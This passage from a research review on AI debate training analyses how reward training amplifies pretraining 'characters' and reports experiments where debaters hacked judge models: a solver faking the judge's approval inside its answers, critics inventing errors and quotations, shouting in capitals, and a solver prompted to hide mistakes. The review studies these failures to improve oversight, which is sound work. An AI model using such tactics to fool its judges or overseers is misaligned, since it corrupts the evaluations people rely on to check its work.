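One factor of p comes from the rare sampling. The other comes from the softmax, since a probability near zero barely responds to a change in its score. The time to reach 50% is then

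[1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)] / 2d

where one unit of time is a number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. When p is small, the term 1/p dominates, so halving the starting weight roughly doubles the wait.

The natural policy gradient rescales each update by its effect on the output distribution. This cancels one factor of p, leaving dp/dt = d p (1 − p), so a starting weight p takes time ln((1 − p)/p)/d to reach one half. When d = 0.1, halving a small starting weight adds about seven units of time. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that for softmax models this method is multiplicative weights, an algorithm that multiplies each option's weight by an exponential of its payoff at every step. The natural policy gradient is therefore the step-by-step version of the reweighting formula.

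| Explainers' starting weight | Time to 50%, plain gradient | Time to 50%, natural gradient | Chance of appearing in 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 541 | 46 | 8% |
| 5% | 124 | 29 | 34% |
| 33% | 15 | 7 | 96% |

All times are for a ten-point lead in win rate. Under the plain gradient, a character that starts at 1% needs about 37 times as long as one that starts at 33%, though both would reach the same result. Under the natural gradient, it needs less than seven times as long.

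The last column matters because the times assume that the trainer knows the exact average over all possible arguments. In practice, the model writes a small group of arguments for each question, and a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the rewards within each group. If a character has a weight of 1%, a group of eight has an 8% chance of containing any of that character's arguments and less than a 5% chance of containing a winning one. A batch of 64 groups would still contain about five of the character's arguments, three of them winners, so there is a signal, but it is weak and noisy.

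With only two characters, the better one always gains probability on average, but with three it can lose probability at first. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows this with three options, one of which starts at 94%. When the best option started at 5% and the remaining one at 1%, training came close to the optimum in about 100 iterations. With those two probabilities swapped, it took more than 7,000. The policy first moved towards an inferior option and got stuck there, while the probability of the best option fell.

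A debate version of this might start with a bland Assistant at 94%, a showman at 5% and an explainer at 1%. If the showman and the explainer both beat the Assistant, and the explainer wins slightly more often than the showman, training could still turn the Assistant into a showman for most of the run. A developer who stopped after 1,000 updates would wrongly conclude that the judge prefers showmen.

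Mei (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, calls the mechanism self-trapping, because poor alternatives reinforce whichever option currently dominates. The proposed remedy gives extra weight to outputs that are both surprising and better than average, so the time to escape grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. The proofs cover separate options in a table. The theory has a counterexample for networks, which share parameters between options. In a test on handwritten digits, however, a network still recovered from bad starts faster with the new method than with the standard one.

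Shared parameters could help or hurt a rare character. Rewarding one careful concession might strengthen every character that concedes points, and explainers would then grow faster than the table suggests. Rewarding a confident tone might strengthen salesmen along with experts.

### Echo Chamber and the choice of one format

The closest controlled experiment to the whole process replaced characters with formats. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained language models from scratch on known mixtures of text and then trained them by reward, so they could see which part of the mixture the reward strengthened. All the main mixtures contained ordinary mathematical documents. Zhao and colleagues added up to three sets of worked problems, and each set had a format that a program could recognise in the model's answers:

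- TinyGSM has 12.3 million problems whose solutions are short Python functions.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million problems whose solutions are code between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million problems with solutions in prose.

The reward was 1 for a correct final answer to a grade-school problem and 0 otherwise, regardless of format. The models still converged on a single format, usually within the first pass through the training problems, and accuracy rose most at the same time. The table shows which format the models converged on when Zhao and colleagues used PPO, a standard reward-training method. Multipliers show how many times a set was repeated in pretraining.

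| Problem sets in pretraining | Winner, 150 million parameters | Winner, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Python functions | Prose |
| Python functions and prose | Python functions | Prose |
| Python functions and tagged code ×4 | Python functions | Tagged code |
| Python functions and tagged code ×8 | Tagged code | – |

In the smaller models, the format that won was usually the one with the highest accuracy after pretraining, even if it wasn't the most common. With tagged code repeated four times, the model initially wrote 62% of its answers in tagged code and 28% as Python functions, but the functions took over within the first pass. A character that starts out less common can therefore win if it earns more reward and appears often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

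When the tagged code in pretraining was doubled, tagged code took over during reward training instead of Python functions, even though the model started with a similar split between the formats and functions were still more accurate. The trained model was less accurate than the one in which functions had taken over, and its accuracy fell further near the end of training. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of reward training.

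The reweighting formula does not easily explain the reversal, because prior weight and initial win rate both pointed to the same result as before. The extra repetitions must have changed something else. Perhaps the model had learned tagged code so thoroughly that its accuracy in that format improved faster in the first updates, or the reward for one tagged answer spread more easily to others. The study did not test either explanation. Sampling the untrained model and counting its formats would not have predicted the outcome. A developer who counts, before training, how often a debater argues like an advocate could miss an effect of the corpus in the same way.

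The winning format also depended on model size. The larger model trained on all three sets settled on prose, although prose was its rarest format at the start and functions were more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in natural language, while a small one depends on simple, predictable code. If so, the accuracy a format could reach mattered more than its accuracy at the start. This is a reason for caution about small debate experiments, because a small model may win most easily with stock phrases, while a larger one trained on the same corpus may be able to win by careful explanation or subtler deception.

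One format's rise from 28% to 99% is also relevant to the 37% ceiling. Each answer was either right or wrong, as in the case of sure wins and losses. If training had only removed wrong answers, the format would have had to be about 250 times as accurate as its rivals to rise that far. The models evidently behaved as a limited model would, learning to prefer a whole format instead of sorting individual answers. A debater's reward may similarly reach whole characters, even when each verdict depends on details of the argument.

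The training method affected how completely the model converged on one format. Raising the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 left some answers in prose, with similar overall accuracy, and removing the penalty changed little compared with 0.001. GRPO also converged on one format but was less stable. One run was moving towards prose, then switched to Python functions as accuracy dropped and later recovered. Expert iteration, which fine-tunes the original model on its own correct answers, produced only a mild shift towards one format. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to restarting from the same base model in every round.

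Reward training also made the format it selected more consistent. A model pretrained only on Python functions varied less in details that don't affect whether an answer is correct, such as its quotation marks and whether it copied the question into the function's description. A debater might likewise pick up habits of the winning character that do nothing to persuade the judge, such as a lawyer's phrasing.

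A format is much simpler than a character, because it is visible on the page and doesn't involve any attitude to contrary evidence. The reward in these experiments also came from an answer key, so the model couldn't win by exploiting a judge. The experiments therefore support the claim that reward amplifies one part of a pretraining mixture, but they can't show which part a debate judge would favour.

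### Choosing a strategy for each problem

Reward training doesn't always settle on one strategy. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar notation. The first learned only forward reasoning, which applies the operations in order and suits problems that ask for a result. The second learned only backward reasoning, which undoes the operations and suits problems that give the result and ask for the starting number. The third learned both but chose between them at random.

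Krishnamurthy and colleagues then trained all three models by reward on longer problems. The mixed model, which knew both strategies, rose from 47% to 96% correct. The forward-only model stayed at about 58%, and the backward-only model reached 51%, almost entirely through problems that suited backward reasoning. The mixed model learned to match the strategy to the problem in only about 40 updates, but kept improving at carrying out each strategy for much longer. When the researchers made 75% or 90% of the problems suitable for forward reasoning, the share of forward reasoning in the answers rose to match.

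A debater could sort its characters in the same way. It might write as an explainer when assigned the correct answer, where candour helps, and as an advocate when assigned the wrong one, where candour hurts. When sides are assigned, half of all debaters have the wrong answer, so the advocate would write about half of the arguments, whatever the mix of characters in the corpus. A single weight for each character would describe this model badly. The reweighting formula still applies, but separately to each prompt, and the prompt includes the assigned answer.

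In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of reward also depends on how hard the problem is. They pretrained chess models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of move-by-move reasoning and rewarded them for solving puzzles. On easy puzzles, reward training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised correct moves from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model had preferred from the start.

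This happened even though the reward never went to a wrong solution. It probably happened because habits learned on other puzzles carried over to positions where they didn't work. A debate judge can reward wrong arguments directly, so a persuasive habit that wins on easy questions could spread to hard ones with even less correction.

### Building arguments that no character wrote

If reward could only choose among existing characters, the corpus would set a firm limit on what kind of debater could emerge. Controlled studies from 2026 conflict on whether this limit exists. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that reward produced no new strategies. Their model learned to solve chains of three to five linked problems only if its fine-tuning data had included chains of two. A model that had seen every kind of single problem, but no chains, didn't improve.

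Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found that reward can build new strategies. They pretrained a model on examples of rewriting strings of symbols by rule, one small step at a time. Solving the harder problems in single steps would have exceeded the length limit. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the test problems in 1,024 attempts each, but after reward training it solved some within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several steps into one valid shortcut and to reuse those shortcuts on other problems. The same happened when a 4-billion-parameter language model was trained to simplify logical circuits. After reward training, that model also used a type of simplification that its training had neither demonstrated nor required.

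The pretraining data still mattered, but the number of simplifying steps in it was a poor guide to its effect. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often these steps followed one another in the pretraining text, and more chaining led to more shortcuts later. In a control run, the text contained about as many simplifying steps overall, but they tended to stand alone, and the shortcuts mostly failed to develop. By analogy, a corpus might contain many isolated concessions and hedges but few complete arguments in which a writer weighs evidence and changes position. Such a corpus might give reward training little to build a truth-seeking debater from, despite its many candid sentences.

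The ability to combine steps could also produce a persuasive character that no writer in the corpus matches. If samples that combined a scientist's careful tone, a lawyer's selection of evidence and an advertiser's repetition won debates, a debater could learn to use all three together. The starting weights of the three characters would be a poor guide to how often the combination appeared after training.

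Abdulsalam and colleagues also compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own successful answers. Imitation copied every step of those answers, including harmless invalid ones. GRPO made a pattern less likely if it was more common in failed answers to the same problem than in successful ones, and the resulting model produced far fewer invalid steps. In debate, imitating winning transcripts might preserve flattery or false claims that did not contribute to the win. Comparing wins with losses would remove them only if they were more common in losing arguments than in winning ones.

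*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) helps explain why the studies disagree. Qu trained three small language models on two operations on strings of digits, then rewarded them for applying both in sequence. All three could do each operation almost perfectly, but before the reward none solved any combined test problem in 64 attempts. Two learned nothing from the reward, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, went from 0% to 48% on these problems, on average.

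Unlike the other two models, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reward training began, so there were successful attempts for the reward to strengthen. The other two could also learn once they had a few successes. After 100 examples of combined problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6% of test problems on a single attempt, and reward training raised this to 45%.

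Qu's results fit a simple account that reward can strengthen and build on very rare successes but has no effect on successes that never occur. A starting weight of 1% on a truth-seeking debater might therefore be workable, given enough samples. But if a debater never concedes a point, perhaps because its prompt forbids it, the judge has no concessions to reward.

### Whether the effect of the start washes out

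Before a debate run, a developer chooses the prompts and initial parameters, which determine where training starts. The developer also chooses the order of turns, the judge's criteria and how to assign rewards, which determine how training moves from there. One view is that these rules matter much more than the starting point, because with enough computing power the starting point stops affecting the result. In that case, the mix of persuasive and truth-seeking characters in the corpus is mainly a nuisance in small experiments. The opposing view is that the rules allow several stable outcomes, or equilibria, and the starting point determines which of them training reaches. The mix could then decide how honest a fully trained debater is.

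For a fixed reward and penalty, the formula shows how large an advantage is needed to overcome a bad start. If every argument has its character's win rate, a character with starting weight p reaches 50% when its lead in win rate is

b × ln((1 − p)/p)

For a character that starts at 1%, the required lead is 46 points at b = 0.1, about 9 points at b = 0.02 and half a point at b = 0.001. With a weak penalty and unlimited training, the starting weights therefore have little effect on the result wherever the judge clearly prefers one character. When two characters win equally often, their relative odds stay where the corpus and prompt set them, apart from random drift. Equal win rates could be common on questions where the judge can't tell a fair summary from a skilfully selective one.

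In debate the opponent learns too, so a character's win rate may depend on the mix of characters it faces. With only two characters, the gap between their win rates is the same whatever the mix. Suppose explainers beat advocates with probability q, and two debaters of the same character each win half the time. If a fraction p of opponents are explainers, an explainer wins at the rate 0.5p + q(1 − p) and an advocate at the rate (1 − q)p + 0.5(1 − p). The difference is q − 0.5 for every value of p. The judge's preference between the two characters therefore determines which one wins more often, and an early majority doesn't help either of them.

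With three characters, the result of training can depend on the starting weights. A showman might beat an explainer, a sceptic might beat the showman by exposing his exaggerations, and the explainer might beat the sceptic, who offers no answer of his own. Training could then circle among the three, and the character in front when it stops would depend partly on those weights. If training instead settles at an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, a player's expected result is the same whichever equilibrium it reaches. Two equilibria can still differ greatly in honesty, and the reward would not favour the more honest one.

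These arguments depend on training eventually finding the better strategy. That took more than 7,000 iterations in the three-option example, and Qu's models show that training may never find it without some early success.

The experiments give some support to each view. In Echo Chamber, changing the pretraining mixture led to a different format and lower accuracy, and further training didn't reverse this. But the GRPO run that switched formats partway through shows that an early lead isn't always final. Shen and colleagues made the longest comparison, testing many checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. As they used more compute for reward training, performance afterwards tracked pretraining quality more closely, and the absolute value of the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99. Models pretrained on more text also gained more from each tenfold increase in reward training. They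 found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics.

In chess, the effect of pretraining didn't fade over the range tested. However, most runs stopped before performance levelled off, so the effect might still fade with further training. The study also varied the amount of pretraining and model size, which affect skill. A mixture of characters could behave differently, since a developer can change a debater's manner with one sentence in the prompt but can't make a model better at chess that way.

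Testing the question for debate would require starting the same model from several mixtures, for instance with explainers at 5%, 33% and 80%, training each against the same judge, and tracking how often each debater reports damaging evidence. If the three curves converged, the starting mixture would have had no lasting effect on this behavior. If they levelled off at different heights, the starting mixture would have determined the outcome. If they were still apart and still changing when the budget ran out, the experiment would be inconclusive. That result is likely for the run that starts at 5%, based on the calculations for a rare character under the plain gradient.

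## What judges have rewarded in debate training

We can't tell from the reweighting formula which character a judge will favour, because that depends on which arguments persuade the judge. A few groups have trained language models on a debate judge's verdicts. In their experiments, the reward generally made solvers more accurate, but it also led critics to make exaggerated or false objections.

### Training on stories the judge could not read

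The earliest experiments used questions about a story the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues sampled several arguments and kept the one a judge model found most convincing, without updating any model's parameters. They found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Anthropic (2023) had already described a version that used self-play, in which a model practises against copies of itself, and a judge trained on questions whose answers the experimenters knew.

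Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to debate in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They first trained a calibrated judge, one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. They then trained the debaters with a variant of Direct Preference Optimization, which makes a preferred argument more probable relative to a rejected one. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this line of work, the calibrated judge mattered because the judge model in Khan and colleagues' experiments had believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. With the calibrated judge, debate was the only format in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

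These results are about the judges' verdicts, not the debaters' honesty. The experimenters gave each debater a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer, so no debater could respond to the reward by choosing the truth. Hiding the story from the judge also favours debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, so some of the gain may come from quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

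### A solver and a critic on mathematics problems

In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Alice had no assigned answer to defend. A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class network played both Alice and her critic, Bob, on competition-style math problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model with fixed parameters. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out problems. The network that played Alice and Bob started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

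Kenton and colleagues compared debate with single-player training, in which the judge saw only Alice's solution. To estimate the ceiling, they also ran one experiment with rewards from the answer key. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with a single player and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between single-player training and training with the answer key.

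To see whether Alice was fooling the judge, they tracked how well its verdicts matched the answer key. Their measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that it rejects. The coefficient is 1 when the judge is always right and 0 when its verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.63. If Alice learns tricks that get 25 of the wrong solutions accepted, her average reward rises from 75% to 90%, but the coefficient falls to 0.15.

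In single-player training, Alice's reward kept rising while the coefficient fell steadily and her accuracy declined after its peak. In debate, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the two-point difference in peak accuracy. A developer without an answer key could not tell when to stop single-player training.

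Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but this overstates their confidence because they treat repeated attempts at the same question as independent. Debate also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Slower training could delay judge hacking, and a single-player run at the lower rate would show by how much. Slower training may not be the whole explanation, because matches between earlier and later checkpoints suggest that both players had mostly stopped improving by 40% of the way through training. Those matches showed no clear cycling between strategies.

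The lone Alice learned to write fake reviews of her own work in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who did not take part in these runs. About 90% of her solutions contained such reviews when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. One problem was to count the orders in which a secretary could type the letters left after lunch. Alice wrongly assumed that the last letter would arrive before the secretary typed any of the others. She then wrote that Bob could find no flaws and that the judge would follow the logic, and the judge accepted her answer. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

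Few people write a judge's verdict into their own argument, so this behaviour is hard to trace to a common character in the corpus. The prompt described both Bob and the judge, and Alice may have combined those roles with the familiar form of a review.

These persuasive habits also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. The gap between training and held-out reward was much larger when the reward came from the answer key than when it came from the judge, and this difference grew when Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training data. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, even a few questions that reward persuasion could make a debater more persuasive everywhere.

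### What the critic learned

In debate, Alice stopped imitating the judge, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Bob learned two kinds of criticism. He pointed out steps Alice had skipped, which often convinced the judge. He also raised quibbles about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles sometimes won him a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority.

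Two late transcripts show the difference. In one, Alice minimised an expression using a boundary value that the variables could not reach. Bob identified this error in one short paragraph, and the judge ruled against her. In the other, Alice correctly solved a problem about a geometric sequence and separately checked the case where the first term was zero. Bob claimed this check contradicted her rule. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected his objection.

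Bob's criticism was this restrained only because the experimenters limited its length. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge tended to believe longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced Bob's reward in proportion to any excess. At 150 words, he used bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy held steady. They conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players. However, the limits could also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error that takes more than 150 words to describe.

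Late in training, Bob nitpicked in the same way and rarely conceded, whether he had started with the "Honest Broker" prompt or the "Incentive-Aligned" one. This is good evidence that reward can overcome an instruction to be truthful. However, the "Incentive-Aligned" prompt appears to account for just one of the four main debate runs. Kenton and colleagues also describe the similarity only in words, without giving separate rates of concession or false criticism for each prompt, so they could have missed a modest lasting difference.

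Training the same starting network with a weaker judge produced a worse critic. The experimenters turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answer to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Bob, the critic, now relied mainly on bluffs, which easily swayed the judge. He invented quotations, falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and wrote in capitals.

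Giving Alice a rebuttal helped this judge and raised Alice's accuracy nearly to its level in two-turn debates under the stronger judge. But she also began using capitals, bold text and accusations against Bob in her rebuttals. The stronger judge gained nothing from rebuttals in preliminary runs, presumably because it was already checking the mathematics.

### Rewarding a solver that was told to deceive

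Kenton and colleagues also tested whether reward could correct a bad starting character. They started Alice with the prompt telling her to hide an error in her solution. In some runs, they also gave Bob his misaligned prompt, which told him to defend wrong solutions and discredit correct ones.

In a clumsy early attempt, Alice had to find the smallest whole number for which the number itself and its second to eighth roots, each rounded down, were all different. She showed that every case she had tried failed, then gave 1,024 as the answer without explanation. The judge ruled against her.

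| Judge | Who was told to deceive | Format | Solver's accuracy | Effect on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Alice | Single player | Starts much lower, reaches a peak similar to that with the usual prompt | Hacking later in training |
| Standard | Alice | Debate | Also recovers to its usual peak | More robust than with a single player |
| Weakened | Alice | Single player | Starts lower, rises, then falls | Hacking, but slower than with the usual prompt |
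| Weakened | Alice | Debate | Recovers, as with the standard judge | More robust than with a single player |
| Weakened | Alice and Bob | Debate | Peak roughly matches debate with the usual prompts | Less accurate than with the usual prompts |

Alice learned to ignore her instructions in every format, and her later solutions looked the same as those from runs with the usual prompt. So debate was not necessary to remove the initial deception. A judge who could often recognise a wrong answer was enough, because honest solving received more reward than sabotage. The formats differed after that. With the weakened judge, the single player took about 20% of training to learn to ignore the prompt, and then began to hack. Kenton and colleagues think the hacking was slower than usual because her reward was already high, leaving less to gain.

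Bob, however, kept inventing arithmetic errors and other flaws throughout training with the weakened judge, and the judge kept believing him. His reward was the share of the votes that Alice did not get, so it discouraged him from following his instruction to defend wrong solutions but encouraged him to follow his instruction to discredit correct ones. The same training run could push Alice towards honest work while strengthening Bob's dishonesty.

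The experiment is too narrow to show that debate reward corrects bad characters. The deception came from a prompt, and the network kept all its mathematical skill and its habits as an assistant, so honest solutions probably remained common enough in its samples for the reward to reinforce them. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test and leave deception learned through training for future work. They also scored Alice only on her final answer, so a solver who hid her doubts about a correct answer would have counted as fully recovered.

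### A harsher critic in a second experiment

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with openly available models. Kenton and colleagues discuss it as concurrent work. The solver and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the main judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment used the harder problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. In the shorter format, the critic responded once to a proposed solution, and the longer format added a rebuttal from the solver and a final reply from the critic.

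The solver's accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, debate did better than single-player training but worse than training on the answer key, as the experimenters had expected. With a copy of the debaters' own model as the judge, the formats performed about equally. That judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly from the start, so a critic had little to add.

The judge's verdicts worsened at the same time. In the longer format, the Llama judge became much less accurate after the first 50 updates, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, often for falling short of a complete proof. It also learned to agree with the solver at first and attack in its final turn. This probably worked because the solver had no objection to answer in its rebuttal and could not speak again after the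 attack. The Qwen judge also began to reject more correct solutions, though the change was slower and smaller.

The solver could still improve under such a hostile judge because training compares attempts at the same problem. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but correct solutions still receive more reward on average than wrong ones. Wells and colleagues suggest that a developer who plans to use only the solver might accept a dishonest critic. That would be risky if the same network plays both roles, since habits it learns as the critic could affect its other work.

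Their results are preliminary. The plotted runs used one random seed and one dataset. The experimenters had refined the prompts for debate more than those for the single player, which may have favoured debate. The debaters' prompts also included a note about seeking the truth, and the experimenters did not test debate without it. The note did not prevent the false criticism, though it may have delayed it.

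Kenton and colleagues point out that this starting model could already solve most of the problems, which they believe is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used problems that left more room for improvement, which may partly explain why their critic was milder. Their word limits and stronger judge probably also contributed.

### What an honest critic can earn

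A simple calculation shows why a good solver makes honest criticism unrewarding. Let a be the fraction of the solver's answers that are correct, and let h be the fraction of wrong answers that the judge rejects after hearing the real error. The judge rejects a fraction f of correct answers when the critic confirms them and a larger fraction s when the critic invents an objection. On average, an honest critic earns

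(1 − a)h + af

and a critic that attacks every answer earns

(1 − a)h + as

The second critic gains an extra a(s − f), so the advantage of false criticism grows with the solver's accuracy. In an invented example, h is 90%, f is 2% and s is 12%. If three-quarters of the answers are correct, the honest critic earns 0.24 and the one that always attacks earns 0.315. If 95% are correct, the honest critic earns 0.064 and the other earns 0.159, about two and a half times as much.

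A person who raised false alarms this often would lose credibility, but a frozen judge carries nothing over from one debate to the next, so it doesn't penalize the critic for earlier false alarms. The judge in Anthropic's 2023 proposal could have learned to discount such alarms, but only if its training included debaters that behaved this way.

Another remedy is to reward the critic for accuracy. Kenton and colleagues tried this with answer-key labels and a fixed solver. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge to reach the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.

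Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested a game with a similar remedy. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The estimator's reward is −(y − p)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if a stronger model later finds the claim true and 0 otherwise. Honest probabilities earn the most on average. They report that the players still settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information, and they attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient training can learn. But both players started from a model with only 1 billion parameters, which might have been too small to play the game well under any reward.

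### When a critic helps the judge

Critics can be useful when they have not been trained to win. Without training any models, Elasky and colleagues let a critic agree or disagree with a proposed solution and measured how well the judge separated right answers from wrong ones. They compared this form of debate with a format in which the solver alone defended its answer, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

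They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The F1 score for each class is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the fraction of the judge's labels for that class that are right, and recall R is the fraction of answers in that class that the judge labels correctly. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

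| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate (points) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

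Debate helped the first three pairs, mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. A simpler judge prompt reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points. The last two pairs showed no significant change. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it classifies answers better than the judge does alone and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critics were no better than the judges at classifying answers, and the judges tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The study can't show which condition matters more, because it covered only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two.

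Reward training could remove the first condition. The critics in this study were free to agree, so their disagreement was informative. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, a forum discussion of the work, the experimenters accept that their format is not adversarial. If a quarter of the answers are wrong and a critic objects to all of them, its objections classify answers with a macro-F1 of only 0.2. They are then useful only if the judge can tell real errors from invented ones. A judge that takes the critic's word would therefore fail with a reward-trained critic, even though it would have done well enough with an honest one.

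Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* tests an intermediate case. For each of 28 questions in coding, logic and formal mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. The experimenters then calculated what would happen if each player submitted the best of n samples according to the judge. If N samples are ranked from worst to best, this procedure picks the one at rank k with probability

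(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 samples and n = 10, the top sample has an 18% chance of being selected instead of 2%. Selecting this way is similar to early reward training, but it is limited to what the starting model already writes.

On the coding questions, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic whose critiques were not selected reversed the loss of accuracy. Selecting the best critiques as well brought no measurable further gain, though the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small one. A rebuttal helped on coding and logic but hurt on formal mathematics, where giving the solver more tokens to think worked better than debate.

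This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs with fixed critics, which did no better than single-player training. They concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. The results may differ because a trained solver can learn a trick that defeats the fixed critic on every question, whereas Arcadia Alignment selects answers separately for each question. For the same reason, Arcadia Alignment's method could miss a critic that learns one emotional style and uses it everywhere.

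### A character from the text or a strategy from the game

Pretraining text contains many people who reject an argument in strong language, including hostile reviewers, cross-examining lawyers and angry forum commenters. The emotional critic could be one of these characters, made more likely by the reward. Or any capable model might learn to attack every solution, regardless of its pretraining text, because false objections earn reward under the rules.

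Wells and colleagues favour the second explanation. They attribute the behaviour to the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection and give it the last word, and they expect similar behaviour from other models. The results of Kenton and colleagues fit this view. Their critics converged from two very different prompts, and the same starting network quibbled with one judge and bluffed with a weaker one. Its manner also varied by turn. With the weakened judge, Alice wrote ordinary solutions and then angry rebuttals in the same debate. If the reward had selected one angry character for the whole network, her solutions should have become angry too.

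But none of these experiments varied the pretraining text. Both prompts went to the same network, so both critics had learned from the same hostile reviews. The profit calculation also doesn't explain the critics' tone, since a calm false objection would earn the same reward if the judge believed it. For capitals and accusations to become more common during training, the critic must sometimes write them and they must help persuade the judge. The pretraining text could affect both. A judge trained on many harsh reviews of bad work may have learned to treat harshness as a sign of error. The game's incentives are probably enough to explain why critics attack correct answers, but the style of the attacks probably depends on the pretraining text of the critic and the judge.

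The easiest test uses existing runs. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to bring the judge to the true verdict, but did not analyse its transcripts in detail. If that critic rarely invented errors but still wrote in bold and capitals, the usual reward would explain the false content, and the starting model or the judge's preferences would explain the style. Researchers could also sample thousands of critiques from the untrained network. If angry, unfounded critiques were already fairly common, reward would only have had to select them.

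A third test would look for the critic's habits outside debate. Researchers could ask the trained network to comment on a student's essay, or to summarise mixed evidence for someone who isn't judging a debate. If training has produced a hostile character, some of its other traits should appear in these answers, such as contempt for the student or silence about contrary evidence. If training has produced only a strategy for the critic's turn, the answers should not change, although habits can spread between tasks without a full character.

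The most direct test would be to pretrain two small models on the same text, except with hostile reviews and arguments removed from one model's corpus, and then train both as critics before the same judge. If both learned to make unfounded attacks, the game would be enough to produce them. The experimenters would then need to repeat the training with a judge pretrained on the filtered corpus, because an ordinary judge might teach even the critic pretrained on that corpus to sound angry.

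## What rewarding persuasion without an opponent selects

The critics that won debates with false objections faced an opponent, though the rules sometimes kept that opponent from answering. Experiments on advertising and political persuasion have no opponent, so they show more directly what rewarding an audience's approval selects for.

### Simulated customers, voters and readers

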